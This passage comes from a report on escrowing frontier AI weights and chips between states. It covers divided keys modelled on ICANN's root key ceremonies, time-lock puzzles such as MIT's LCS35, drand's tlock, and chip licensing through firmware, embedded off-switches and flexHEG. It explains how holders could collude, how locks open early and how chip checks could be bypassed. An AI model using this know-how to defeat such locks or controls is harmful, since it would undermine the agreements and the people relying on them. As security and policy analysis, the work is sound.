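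The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but the beneficiary of an escrow would have to ask the depositor for another copy of the model, just when the depositor had most reason to refuse. The beneficiary might also never find out whether the holder had really lost its share, so a state that wanted to block a release could falsely claim to have lost its share by accident.

### Fifteen years of key ceremonies

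The longest-running public example of a divided key protects the internet's address system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Computers check that these addresses are genuine using digital signatures, which ultimately depend on a single private key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, has used the key in public ceremonies about four times a year since 2010.

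The root zone key is stored in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers, and three of them must be present to activate a device. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and five shares are needed to use it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign from holding these roles. It also requires the recovery shareholders to prove every year that they still have their shares. A yearly check would be valuable in an escrow too, because a holder with a 2% chance of losing its share each year has a nearly 10% chance of losing it over five years. With the check, the other holders can replace a lost share long before they need it.

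IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists volunteer recovery shareholders from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States. They serve as individuals, and several have done so since 2010.

For ten years, staff solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. Then two ceremonies ran into serious trouble within three months, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA's services (Davies, 2020). In February 2020, the lock on a safe failed, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe while the organisers worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

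The April ceremony fell in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. By the formula above, a 3-of-7 scheme should almost never be blocked, but travel restrictions affected nearly all the officers at once. Three of the seven for the Virginia site lived in the United States, and only two of them could attend on the planned date. Davies remarks that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such an event.

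ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, from holding a normal ceremony to suspending the signatures, which carried a high risk of widespread outages. ICANN chose the third, a ceremony in California with only local staff in the room. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four different staff members and took part by video. The staff made nine months of signatures instead of three, and ICANN kept the extra ones to release on the usual schedule. In December 2020 its key manager, Pavez (2020), announced that the next ceremony would again have only seven local staff present.

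So the volunteers could not really have blocked the signing. They hold the keys to the safe-deposit boxes that store their smart cards, but the boxes are at ICANN's sites, and staff had already drilled open those of two officers who had resigned. The policy sets the same published PIN for every card. ICANN had also designed its sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone in a disaster.

This suits ICANN, because everyone involved wants the signatures to continue. Davies explains that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected use of the key, since ICANN can replace a key it knows somebody has misused. But nobody can replace weights after a rival has copied them, so an escrow has to prevent misuse as well as detect it. Its holders should therefore keep their shares in places that no single party, including the depositor, controls.

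### Who should hold the shares

The parties to the bargain are obvious candidates to hold shares of the key, and having shares may reassure them, but their votes are predictable. A beneficiary would gladly open the file early and would hardly ever block it, while the depositor has every reason to block it and no use for an early opening. Security therefore depends on the neutral holders. Suppose a 4-of-7 scheme has two beneficiaries, two holders from the depositor's side and three neutrals. The beneficiaries need two neutrals to open the file early, and the depositor's side needs two to block it. If each neutral has a 10% chance of wrongly siding with either party, the chance of a wrongful early opening is 2.8%, as is the chance of a wrongful block. That is about ten times the figure for seven independent holders.

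Neutral states can guard a share with their own police and intelligence services, and no foreign court can easily compel them. But many depend on one of the great powers for trade or defence, and a change of government can lead a neutral state to take sides. Giving a single share to a bloc, such as the European Union, keeps its members from counting as several independent holders. But if the bloc decides by unanimity, any one member can withhold the bloc's share.

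An international body has the same problem when its members include both the depositor and the beneficiaries. A rule that its director must hand over the share on a set date would make obstruction harder, but the director could also hand it over early, perhaps under pressure from home. Private institutions such as banks and universities have less to gain from blocking a release, but they are easier to bribe or hack. They can also close or merge within five years, and courts can order them to hand over a share or to withhold it. A mix of holder types and countries is probably best, since an event that disables a bank is unlikely to disable a foreign ministry on another continent.

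Keeping the shares and the encrypted file apart also helps. Neutral holders without a copy of the file cannot use the model even if they pool their shares, so they would need a beneficiary's help. But beneficiaries would have the file, and a secret deal might go unnoticed. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that colluding holders need not show one another their shares, because they can run a joint calculation that reveals only the result. Their remedy is to make recovering the secret require a huge number of simple operations, which one computer can do quickly but a joint calculation cannot. At least one colluder then ends up with evidence against another and can use it to make that holder forfeit a deposit.

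They suggest using the scheme for documents under embargo, which, like weights in escrow, must stay secret until a set date. The scheme cannot help if one party controls t shares, since that party has no accomplice who could betray it. It would also be a weak deterrent for states, which might value a frontier model far more than any deposit they would agree to pay.

Holders can lose their independence in more ordinary ways too. Benaloh and colleagues found that trustees in real elections rarely have the expertise or equipment to act independently. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens using devices and software they had been given. The election administrator kept the devices in its safes, along with backup copies of the keys. The Swiss postal service runs its four key-holding components on four different operating systems, but its own staff run all of them.

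Organisers have an understandable reason to keep copies of the keys, because they are blamed if a trustee loses one. In an escrow, a supplier that secretly kept copies of t shares, the number needed to open the file, could open it alone, even if the official holders were seven separate governments. Each holder therefore needs its own equipment, and staff who can check the software before they use it.

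## Encrypting the weights so that they open on a date

Key holders can open an escrow whenever enough of them agree, which may be too early or never. A beneficiary waiting to receive a model in five years would prefer a lock that opens on a set date. But an encrypted file contains no clock, and a computer's owner can set its clock to any year, so the lock must get the date from another source.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to keep encrypted data locked until a set date. One is a calculation that takes a known length of time and produces the key. The other relies on agents who promise to publish a key on the date. The proposed uses include sealed auction bids, diaries that stay private for fifty years, and a scheme that would let a government read people's messages only after a delay, for example a year.

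### A calculation that nobody can share out

Rivest and colleagues needed a puzzle in which every step of the calculation requires the result of the step before, so that extra computers would not shorten it. They compare it to pregnancy, which two women cannot complete in 4.5 months. A simpler puzzle, a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility in about the right time, fails because a thousand computers would search a thousand times faster and a lucky guess could end the search on the first day.

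Their solution is repeated squaring. The maker of the puzzle picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and does this t times. The result is

b = 2^(2ᵗ) (mod n).

The maker adds b to the file key and publishes the sum, so anyone who has calculated b can subtract it to recover the key.

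With the primes 11 and 23, n is 253, and squaring 2 ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The maker can skip most of these steps by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which here is 10 × 22 = 220. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144, and 2¹⁴⁴ also gives 71.

The shortcut saves little work for ten squarings. For 80 trillion squarings, the exponent 2ᵗ has 80 trillion binary digits, but its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is never longer than n, so the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. A solver cannot work out (p − 1)(q − 1) without factoring n. Nobody knows another shortcut, and cryptographers have shown that, for a restricted class of methods, finding one would be as hard as factoring.

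To keep the key hidden for T seconds from a solver who can do S squarings a second, the maker sets

t = TS.

The maker chooses T, but has to guess S for machines that don't exist yet.

### The puzzle that MIT set for 35 years

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, and Rivest made a puzzle, LCS35, meant to keep it shut for another 35 years. Rivest's (1999) program for the puzzle assumes that computers start at 3,000 squarings a second and get 22% faster each year until 2012, then 7.5% faster each year after that. Adding up the squarings for every year gives t = 79,685,186,856,218, or about 80 trillion.

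These would have taken 842 years at the 1999 speed. Even a solver who bought a faster computer every year, as the program assumes, would have done only 8% of the work by the end of 2012. The length of the lock therefore depended mostly on a forecast of how fast computers would become.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years earlier than forecast, on a single core of an ordinary Intel processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts his computing time at three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. At either figure, his computer averaged more than 700,000 squarings a second, roughly twelve times the program's forecast for those years.

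A second team finished the next month after only two months of computing. It ran a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, and must have reached about 15 million squarings a second. MIT CSAIL quotes Rivest as saying that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that each squaring now takes far fewer resources than he predicted.

Rivest judged in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that his estimate was "within a factor of two", since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. That judgment is generous, because Fabrot didn't start working on the puzzle until about 2016. People would try to open an escrow from the first day, with the best machines they could get.

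### What a 20-fold gap does to a ten-year lock

The FPGA team was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot. If a depositor sets a ten-year puzzle for a good ordinary processor, a state with machines 20 times as fast will open it in six months. If the depositor sets it for the fast machines instead, a beneficiary with ordinary processors will wait 200 years, unless its hardware improves.

Rivest and colleagues expected differences in hardware speed to be manageable, because consumers could buy hardware nearly as fast as what large intelligence agencies used. But a small collaboration using a reprogrammable chip was 20 times as fast as a desktop computer. A state could commission a chip that only squares numbers, which would probably be faster still.

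The gap favours whoever is best at making chips. That may well be the depositor, but it already has the model, so the main winners would be its strongest rivals and the richest beneficiaries. The states that joined because they had fallen behind would get the model last. A beneficiary that finished nine and a half years before the others could also keep quiet about it. A sealed model becomes outdated so quickly that it may still be valuable if opened after six months but is unlikely to be worth running after ten years.

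A cautious depositor will therefore set t for the fastest conceivable machine, so most beneficiaries will wait much longer than the agreed period. It would be hard to prove that a depositor had made the puzzle too long on purpose.

Someone also has to run a computer for ten years to solve a ten-year puzzle, and if they start five years late, the answer comes about five years late. Each squaring uses the previous result, so a single undetected error makes every later result wrong. Rivest and colleagues thought that puzzles might be best for periods of less than a month. A chain of monthly puzzles would open closer to the intended date than one long puzzle, but the depositor would have to hand over a new one every month and could stop at any point.

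In return, nobody else can stop the beneficiary from opening the encrypted weights once it has them and the puzzle. The depositor cannot refuse, and there are no key holders to bribe or persuade.

The beneficiary can read t and estimate how long the work will take, but it cannot check in advance that the answer is the right key, and it might discover that the key is wrong only after ten years of squaring. The protected machines that test and seal the model could prevent this by also making the puzzle. They would then have to erase the primes p and q, because anyone who stole them could open the file at once.

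### Factoring the modulus instead

An attacker who factors n gets the maker's shortcut and can skip the squarings. Using more computers speeds up factoring but not the squarings.

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest number of this kind to be publicly factored had 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was then broken twice in 16 days with the help of AI coding agents. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. The agents had adapted existing software to run on idle graphics chips. In November, other agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), though 2,048-bit numbers remained infeasible to factor.

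For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit modulus is only about 30 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit record, which is far too little for a lock that has to last for years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, estimates that a 2,048-bit modulus, the size Rivest chose in 1999, would be about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the record. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits multiplies the work by nearly 4 million. It also makes each squaring take about twice as long, but the maker can compensate with a smaller t. A lock meant to last for years should therefore use at least 3,072 bits. A longer modulus protects against faster computers and better software, but may not protect against a new method of factoring.

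### Agents who publish a key on the day

Rivest and colleagues proposed a version that uses agents, each of which publishes a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. Before publishing a secret, an agent will use it to encrypt a short message for anyone who asks. The agents don't have to store anything for their users. A depositor would divide its file key into shares and have a different agent encrypt each one, so that the file would still open if a few agents disappeared. The paper notes that corrupt agents might sell their future secrets.

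In a simpler variant that needs no requests, each agent publishes a list of public keys, one for every future date, and releases each matching private key when its date arrives. Rivest and colleagues calculated that daily keys for fifty years would take up only 3.6 megabytes.

The most developed system of this type replaces the list with a single public key. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, built it on top of drand, a service that broadcasts random numbers for anyone to use. A group of companies, universities and foundations called the League of Entropy operates drand. The system works as follows:

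1. The members' computers, called nodes, jointly generate a key pair, and each keeps a share of the private key s. The public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule).
2. The network numbers its rounds, and each number corresponds to an exact time.
3. The depositor finds the number m of the round on the release date. It locks the file key using P and m, without contacting the network.
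4. When round m arrives, each node signs the number m with its share. Enough of these partial signatures combine into a full signature, sH(m), where H(m) is a point that anyone can compute from m.
5. The network broadcasts the signature, which serves as the decryption key.

The signature works as a key because of a function called a pairing, which takes two points and has the property that e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)ᵃᵇ. The depositor picks a random number r, publishes rG with the file, and uses the left-hand side below to hide the file key. The beneficiary has no r, but after round m it has the signature and can calculate the right-hand side:

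e(P, H(m))ʳ = e(G, H(m))ʳˢ = e(rG, sH(m)).

When Gailly and colleagues wrote their paper, the network had 23 nodes and needed signatures from 13 of them. It had broadcast a value every 30 seconds without interruption since August 2020. The League of Entropy now lists 18 member organisations, including Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation and the University of Chile. Its current network for time locks, quicknet, broadcasts every three seconds, according to *future drand*. A five-year lock would therefore point to a round about 53 million ahead.

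### Signing early and refusing to sign

The mathematics allows the nodes to sign round m today. In drand's original network, each message included the previous round's signature, so nobody could know a distant message in advance or encrypt to it. Gailly and colleagues explain that time locks became possible when drand began to sign the round number alone, which everybody knows ahead of time. Because the nodes know it too, any 13 of the 23 could already have produced the signature for a date in 2030.

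The signature for a given round is always the same, so one that the nodes make five years early is identical to one they make on time and leaves no evidence that they made it early. It also opens every other file locked to that round. If the colluding nodes rebuild the private key, they can open everything ever locked with the network's public key. The League's members joined to provide random numbers and may not be ready to defend a frontier model against a foreign intelligence service.

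*Decentralized Privacy-preserving Timed Execution in Blockchain-based Smart Contract Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) describes a scheme designed to deter collusion. A user secretly picks trustees from a large pool, so a briber would struggle to know whom to approach. Every trustee pays a deposit and loses it for releasing its information early, failing to release it, or revealing that it is a trustee. Li and Palanisamy tested the scheme on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain. It suits private bids and votes, but deposits deter states as weakly here as they do with divided keys.

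With 13 of 23 nodes needed to sign, 11 can block a signature. The nodes have no list of locked files, but the release date of an escrow between states would be public, and 11 nodes could refuse to sign that round. Other users would hardly notice a gap of three seconds. The depositor can make this harder by locking a small copy of the file key to each of the following day's 28,800 rounds. The nodes would then have to stop the service for a whole day, disrupting everyone who relies on it, such as the data-storage network Filecoin. This protection would be lost if states built a network only for their escrow, because stopping it would affect only the beneficiaries.

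### When the network closes before the date

drand (2023) declared time-lock encryption ready for general use that March, on a new network called fastnet. About three months later, Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, announced that fastnet would close at the end of the year. The cause was a small programming error that didn't affect security, but made the signatures incompatible with a forthcoming internet standard.

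The League considered leaving the error in place, but expected this to discourage new users. Running the old and new networks side by side would have increased the load on the nodes by 90%. Closing fastnet at once would have stranded its users. The members voted to wind it down over several months, cutting the number of nodes from 21 to 14 and the number needed to sign from 11 to 8, and then to delete their shares of the key.

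Any file locked to a date after the shutdown would stay locked permanently, because no one would produce the signature for its round. Romailler advised developers to tell their users to encrypt such files again on the new network. The League couldn't warn the users itself, because anyone can lock a file without telling the network.

Encrypting the weights again requires the original file or its key, which in an escrow only the depositor has. A closure in year four would therefore leave the beneficiary dependent on the depositor again, as would the loss of too many key shares. The depositor could benefit from the closure even without having caused it.

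A five-year lock would also depend on organisations that change. Protocol Labs looked after drand for four years and later spun the team off as a separate firm, Randamu, according to a notice listed alongside drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*.

Drand's software already allows departing members to pass their shares on to new operators, and an escrow agreement could require them to do so instead of deleting the shares. The depositor could also divide the file key among three separately run networks, so that signatures from any two would open the file. The file would then still open if one network closed, and opening it early would require collusion in two networks.

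### Encrypting to an event

Witness encryption would in theory avoid both the long calculation and the agents. It locks a message to a mathematical statement, and anyone with a proof of the statement can open it. The statement could be that the Bitcoin blockchain has reached a certain length. Bitcoin's users add a block about every ten minutes by doing a large amount of computation, so the chain would serve as a clock. Its latest blocks would be the proof. No one would hold a key that could leak or go missing, and the beneficiary wouldn't have to run a computer for five years.

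Gailly and colleagues describe a 2018 design of this kind. It relies on multilinear maps, mathematical objects that nobody has yet constructed securely, so it remains theoretical. An attacker with more computing power than all of Bitcoin's users might also be able to build a false chain that reaches the required length early.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Time-lock puzzle | tlock |
|---|---|---|
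| Who can open it early | Anyone with much faster hardware, or anyone who factors n | Enough nodes acting together, without leaving evidence |
| What makes it open late | Slow hardware, a late start or an interrupted calculation | A long outage |
| What keeps it shut for good | The solver gives up, or the puzzle hides the wrong key | The network closes before the date |
| Who can cancel it | Nobody, once the beneficiary has the puzzle | Enough nodes refusing to sign |
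| What a large quantum computer could do | Factor n and open the file at once | Work out the private key and open every file |

Tlock is clearly better than a puzzle for keeping an agreed date, and Rivest and colleagues themselves recommended agents where exact timing matters. A puzzle is better for a beneficiary that worries mainly about refusal and has fast enough hardware. Neither lets the depositor and the beneficiary call off a release by agreement, because the beneficiary could keep a copy of the locked file and open it anyway.

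Quantum computers are a serious problem for both. The best quantum factoring demonstration listed on the site *Is RSA broken?* factored the number 21, but the site also cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits would be enough to factor a 2,048-bit modulus. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine would expose everything encrypted with tlock.

This encryption may be breakable even without quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but said that the US government's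 post-quantum standards were not among them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. A time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of modulus as RSA, and tlock uses elliptic curves.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat from quantum computers, but a lock on AI weights has to hold for years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027. A depositor cannot do the same for a file it has already handed over, because the beneficiary can keep the old version and wait for somebody to break its encryption. New escrows should therefore not rely on either lock in its present form.

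There are replacements for both. The agents' simpler variant, with a public key for each date, works with any public-key encryption, including the post-quantum standards. An escrow with ten release dates would need only ten key pairs from each agent. There has been little research on post-quantum versions of the signatures that tlock requires.

A puzzle can avoid factoring by repeatedly applying a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces a file's fingerprint, to its own output. The maker has no mathematical shortcut, but can calculate many sections of the chain of results at the same time and use the end of each section to encrypt the start of the next. With 1,000 processors, the maker could prepare a five-year puzzle in under two days, while a solver would still have to work through the sections in order. Differences in hardware speed would matter as much as before.

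The post-quantum standards are also open to doubt. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, examines a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several of them. The attack is currently far less efficient than older ones, which are themselves far from practical, but the group expects improvements. The group recommends using the highest available security level and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Depositors should follow this advice and lock the file key so that an attacker has to break two unrelated schemes to get it.

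A designer can also split the file key into two shares, both needed to open the file, and lock one with a puzzle and the other until a date. A state with fast hardware then still has to wait for the date, and if the agents release their key early, the weights stay locked until somebody solves the puzzle. But the puzzle must be short enough for the slowest beneficiary to finish on time. In a five-year escrow, the puzzle might take an ordinary processor four years, and a machine 20 times as fast would solve it in under two and a half months. For the rest of the five years, only the agents would be keeping that machine's owner from the weights.

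## Building chips that run only with a valid licence

Unlike weights, which a lock no longer controls once somebody opens it, chips can stay locked for their whole working lives. A leading state could therefore deliver AI chips at the start of an agreement but block most of their use until later.

An owner can block a remote stop command by unplugging the network cable or putting the machine in a shielded room. Designers therefore rely on licences that expire. A chip cut off from the outside world can't receive a new licence, so it stops when its current one runs out. This is a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

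Requiring chips to renew their licences suits a government worried about stolen or smuggled chips. It is awkward for the beneficiary of an escrow, because the authoriser (whoever holds the signing key for the licences) can refuse each renewal.

If each renewal fails with probability P, the chance of at least one failure in k renewals is

1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

Suppose that any four of seven states can renew a licence by signing it, and that each fails to sign 10% of the time, the same invented figure as for key holders. A single renewal then fails 0.27% of the time. Over five years of weekly renewals, 260 in all, the chance of at least one failure is 51%. Overlapping licences remove most of this risk. If every chip always has permission to run for the next four weeks, renewal would have to fail by accident four weeks in a row to stop it. But if four states have decided to refuse, the overlap gives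 the beneficiary only four more weeks.

### Licences in existing firmware

The simplest version needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licence as a small signed file with three entries: the chip's ID, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) that it allows. The chip's firmware handles it as follows:

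1. When the chip starts up or has used up its last licence, it looks for one that carries its own ID and a valid signature.
2. It checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
3. It records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs, and halts at zero.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip. Cycles measure running time rather than useful work, but every AI chip can count them, and the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

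The chip must be able to reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, as well as older versions that lack the licence check. It also needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100 chip has all of these, but it is unclear how much of the protected memory is free. The safest kind consists of fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds may be unused. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip with a five-year life would need licences that last about 18 days each.

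This design could work on chips already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six. But only the manufacturer can sign the new firmware, and the owner of an unrestricted chip has little reason to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty, or of easy approval for future purchases. A depositor in an escrow could more simply install the firmware before delivering the chips.

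Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences, but advises against the manufacturer, which might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. Several regulators could share the job, and a licence would need signatures from two-thirds of them. The manufacturer would still have some power, because it signs the firmware, which contains the public key the chip uses to check licences. It could issue firmware with a different key or no licence check. It could not shut down a chip this way if the owner declined the update. But the manufacturer and the beneficiary could together unlock the chips early without any of the regulators, however many share the licence key.

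Petrie treats stockpiling licences as a way to evade the system, because an owner with saved licences can keep running its chips after the authoriser stops signing new ones. An escrow could use stockpiling deliberately, since an authoriser that hands over five years of licences in advance gives up its power to refuse for that period.

The main weakness is that the check happens in one place, and somebody with physical access may be able to defeat it. Petrie expects such an attack to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also recommends periodic authorisation, presents such firmware as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security. That is enough for export control, where every disabled chip helps. It is less reassuring for a depositor whose hundred thousand chips are held by a rival state, which could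 spread the cost of an attack over all of them.

### Thousands of small locks in each chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes replacing the single check with thousands of independent ones. A security block performs each check. It controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition or the routing of data, and stops that work unless the block has a valid licence. An attacker, who usually needs to find only one gap in a defence, would have to defeat many of these blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

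Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs that number and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, and raises its allowance.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

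The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

Each licence is valid only for the random number it was issued for, so an owner cannot reuse it. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block requested two licences a day for five years, they would use more than 36 trillion random numbers. The chance that a new number matched any of these would be about 10⁻²⁵.

The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate this accounts for most of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for a block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is

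(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%,

which is also roughly their share of the chip's area. The larger cost is time. Manufacturers would have to design the blocks into new chips, which takes years, and cannot add them to chips already sold. A flaw in the blocks could also stop an honest owner's chips.

The proposed design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend. Petrie treats a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them as a more ambitious case, but an escrow between states would ordinarily have to handle it.

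Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser open here too, and mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Whoever is chosen will have to automate the signing, because daily renewal for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each takes a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 a second. Automation makes refusal more conspicuous, because an official who wants to stop the chips has to interrupt a running service instead of putting off a signature. It also makes the people who maintain that service important, even if the agreement never mentions them.

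The beneficiary cannot stockpile licences, because nobody can sign one before the block has produced its random number. Petrie describes a variant, for people who distrust random number generators, in which each block combines its own ID with a counter and burns a fuse for every licence. About 2,000 fuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. Because the ID and counter are predictable, an authoriser could sign all the licences on the first day, which would let a depositor give up its power to refuse them later.

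Another problem with the main design is that it uses elliptic-curve signatures, the same family of cryptography that is now in doubt for time locks. Anyone who learned to forge them could license every chip, and the public key is part of the circuit, so no update can change it. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that an attacker who breaks one kind is still stopped by the others.

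One kind of licence uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the values of 50 bits that the block picks at random. Over five years, about 100 monthly licences would reveal at most 5,000 of the bits. Somebody who had recorded every licence would then know about half of the next 50 and have to guess the other 25, which takes about 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts. If the block allows one attempt a second, this would take roughly a year.

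Mixing kinds of block increases the risk to the beneficiary. The chip runs only if every kind has its licence, so each additional kind adds a secret that the authoriser could lose. The cryptographers who required all three trustees to open their election made the same trade-off.

### Rules that a second processor enforces

Both types of licence control only whether a chip may run. The most ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), also controls what the chip may do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build flexHEG's two main parts, the guarantee processor and the secure enclosure around it.

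The guarantee processor enforces a ruleset, which might limit the size of a training run or allow only certain models. To do this, it must monitor the chip's work, keep accurate time and be able to stop the chip. It should also be powerful enough to repeat some of the calculations as a check. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main computing units, so rechecking the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

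Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor where the chip's data has to pass through it. A promising place is the network interface controller, which connects the chip to others in the data centre. The controller is replaceable, and Amazon already fits its own in one Nvidia system, so another company might be able to build a flexHEG version without much help from the chip's designer.

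The enclosure stops the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. A casing that only reveals tampering is enough for checking what a chip has done in the past. A promise about future use needs a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it, since an owner that no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break the seal openly. Such casings exist for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though somebody broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat.

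Whether flexHEG works on chips already sold depends on how it is built. New firmware for existing components would be the quickest option and the least secure. Retrofitted parts would take longer and still need an enclosure to hold them in place. Building everything into new chips would be the most secure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. They expect older chips to remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

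An escrow would not have to wait that long. Old chips matter for an agreement that limits everyone's training, because a cheat could use them, but an escrow that releases computing power needs the lock only on the chips it delivers. The relevant part of the estimate is therefore the one to four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase from the lock of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% with high-level support.

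The signatories of the ruleset take the place of the authoriser. The guarantee processor accepts a change to the ruleset only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it, and minor and major changes can require different signatures. A ruleset could therefore contain the terms of a release from the start, so nobody would have to issue a new licence each week. But Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. A majority large enough to pass such an update could use it to take away the minority's vote on later ones, unless the original ruleset forbids it.

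### Losing the connection or the signing key

The three designs fail in different ways:

| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | The chip runs until its stored licences run out | The chip runs until its allowance runs out or the power fails | The chip keeps running, unless its ruleset requires regular updates |
| The authoriser loses its signing key | Chips stop as their licences run out, but new firmware can bring in a new key | Chips stop permanently | Nobody can change the ruleset, and chips that need regular updates stop |
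| Somebody steals the signing key | The thief can license chips until their owners install a new key | The thief can license every chip with the matching public key, permanently | The thief can change the ruleset, if it has enough of the keys |

A broken connection is the easiest of these to survive. Firmware licences are small files that can travel by email or on a memory stick, and Petrie says even chips with no network connection could use them. The embedded off-switch needs traffic in both directions, because the authoriser has to receive the random numbers before issuing a licence. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. A power cut during a network failure would still stop the chips at once, because it erases their allowance.

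Losing the key is more serious. With firmware licences, the manufacturer can repair the damage by issuing a new public key, but only because it kept control of the firmware. The embedded off-switch removes that control, so the manufacturer can't make this repair. Petrie's precautions are to keep backup copies of the key in several countries, require several parties to sign together, and use different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit how many chips a thief can unlock and how many a single lost key can disable. Backups are as risky here as they are with divided keys.

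The theft of a licence key is also hard to repair. The authoriser would want every chip to switch to a new key, but the owners who have benefited from the stolen one will not install it. In an escrow, the beneficiary has the most to gain from a stolen key, and it also decides what is installed on its chips.

### Finding a chip without locking it

Most practical work at the end of 2026 concerns where chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location verification and licensing as separate mechanisms. A location check only gives people information. Passing it gives a chip no new permission, and a chip found in the wrong country keeps running until somebody acts.

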